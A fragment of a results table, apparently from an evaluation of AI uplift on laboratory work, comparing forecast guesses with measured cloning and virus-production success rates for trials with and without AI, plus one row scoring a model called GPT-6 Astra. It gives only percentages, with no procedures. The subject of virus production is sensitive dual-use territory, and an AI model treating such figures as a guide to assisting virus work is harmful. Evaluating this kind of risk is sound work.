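| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | Two single-task scores, multiplied | 100% | 11 of 11 completed runs |
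| Laboratory trial, with AI | Guesses made before the trial | 40.4% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory trial, without AI | Guesses made before the trial | 18.8% | 6.6% |
| Laboratory trial, with AI | Measured cloning and virus-production rates, multiplied | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory trial, without AI | Measured cloning and virus-production rates, multiplied | 2.2% | 6.6% |
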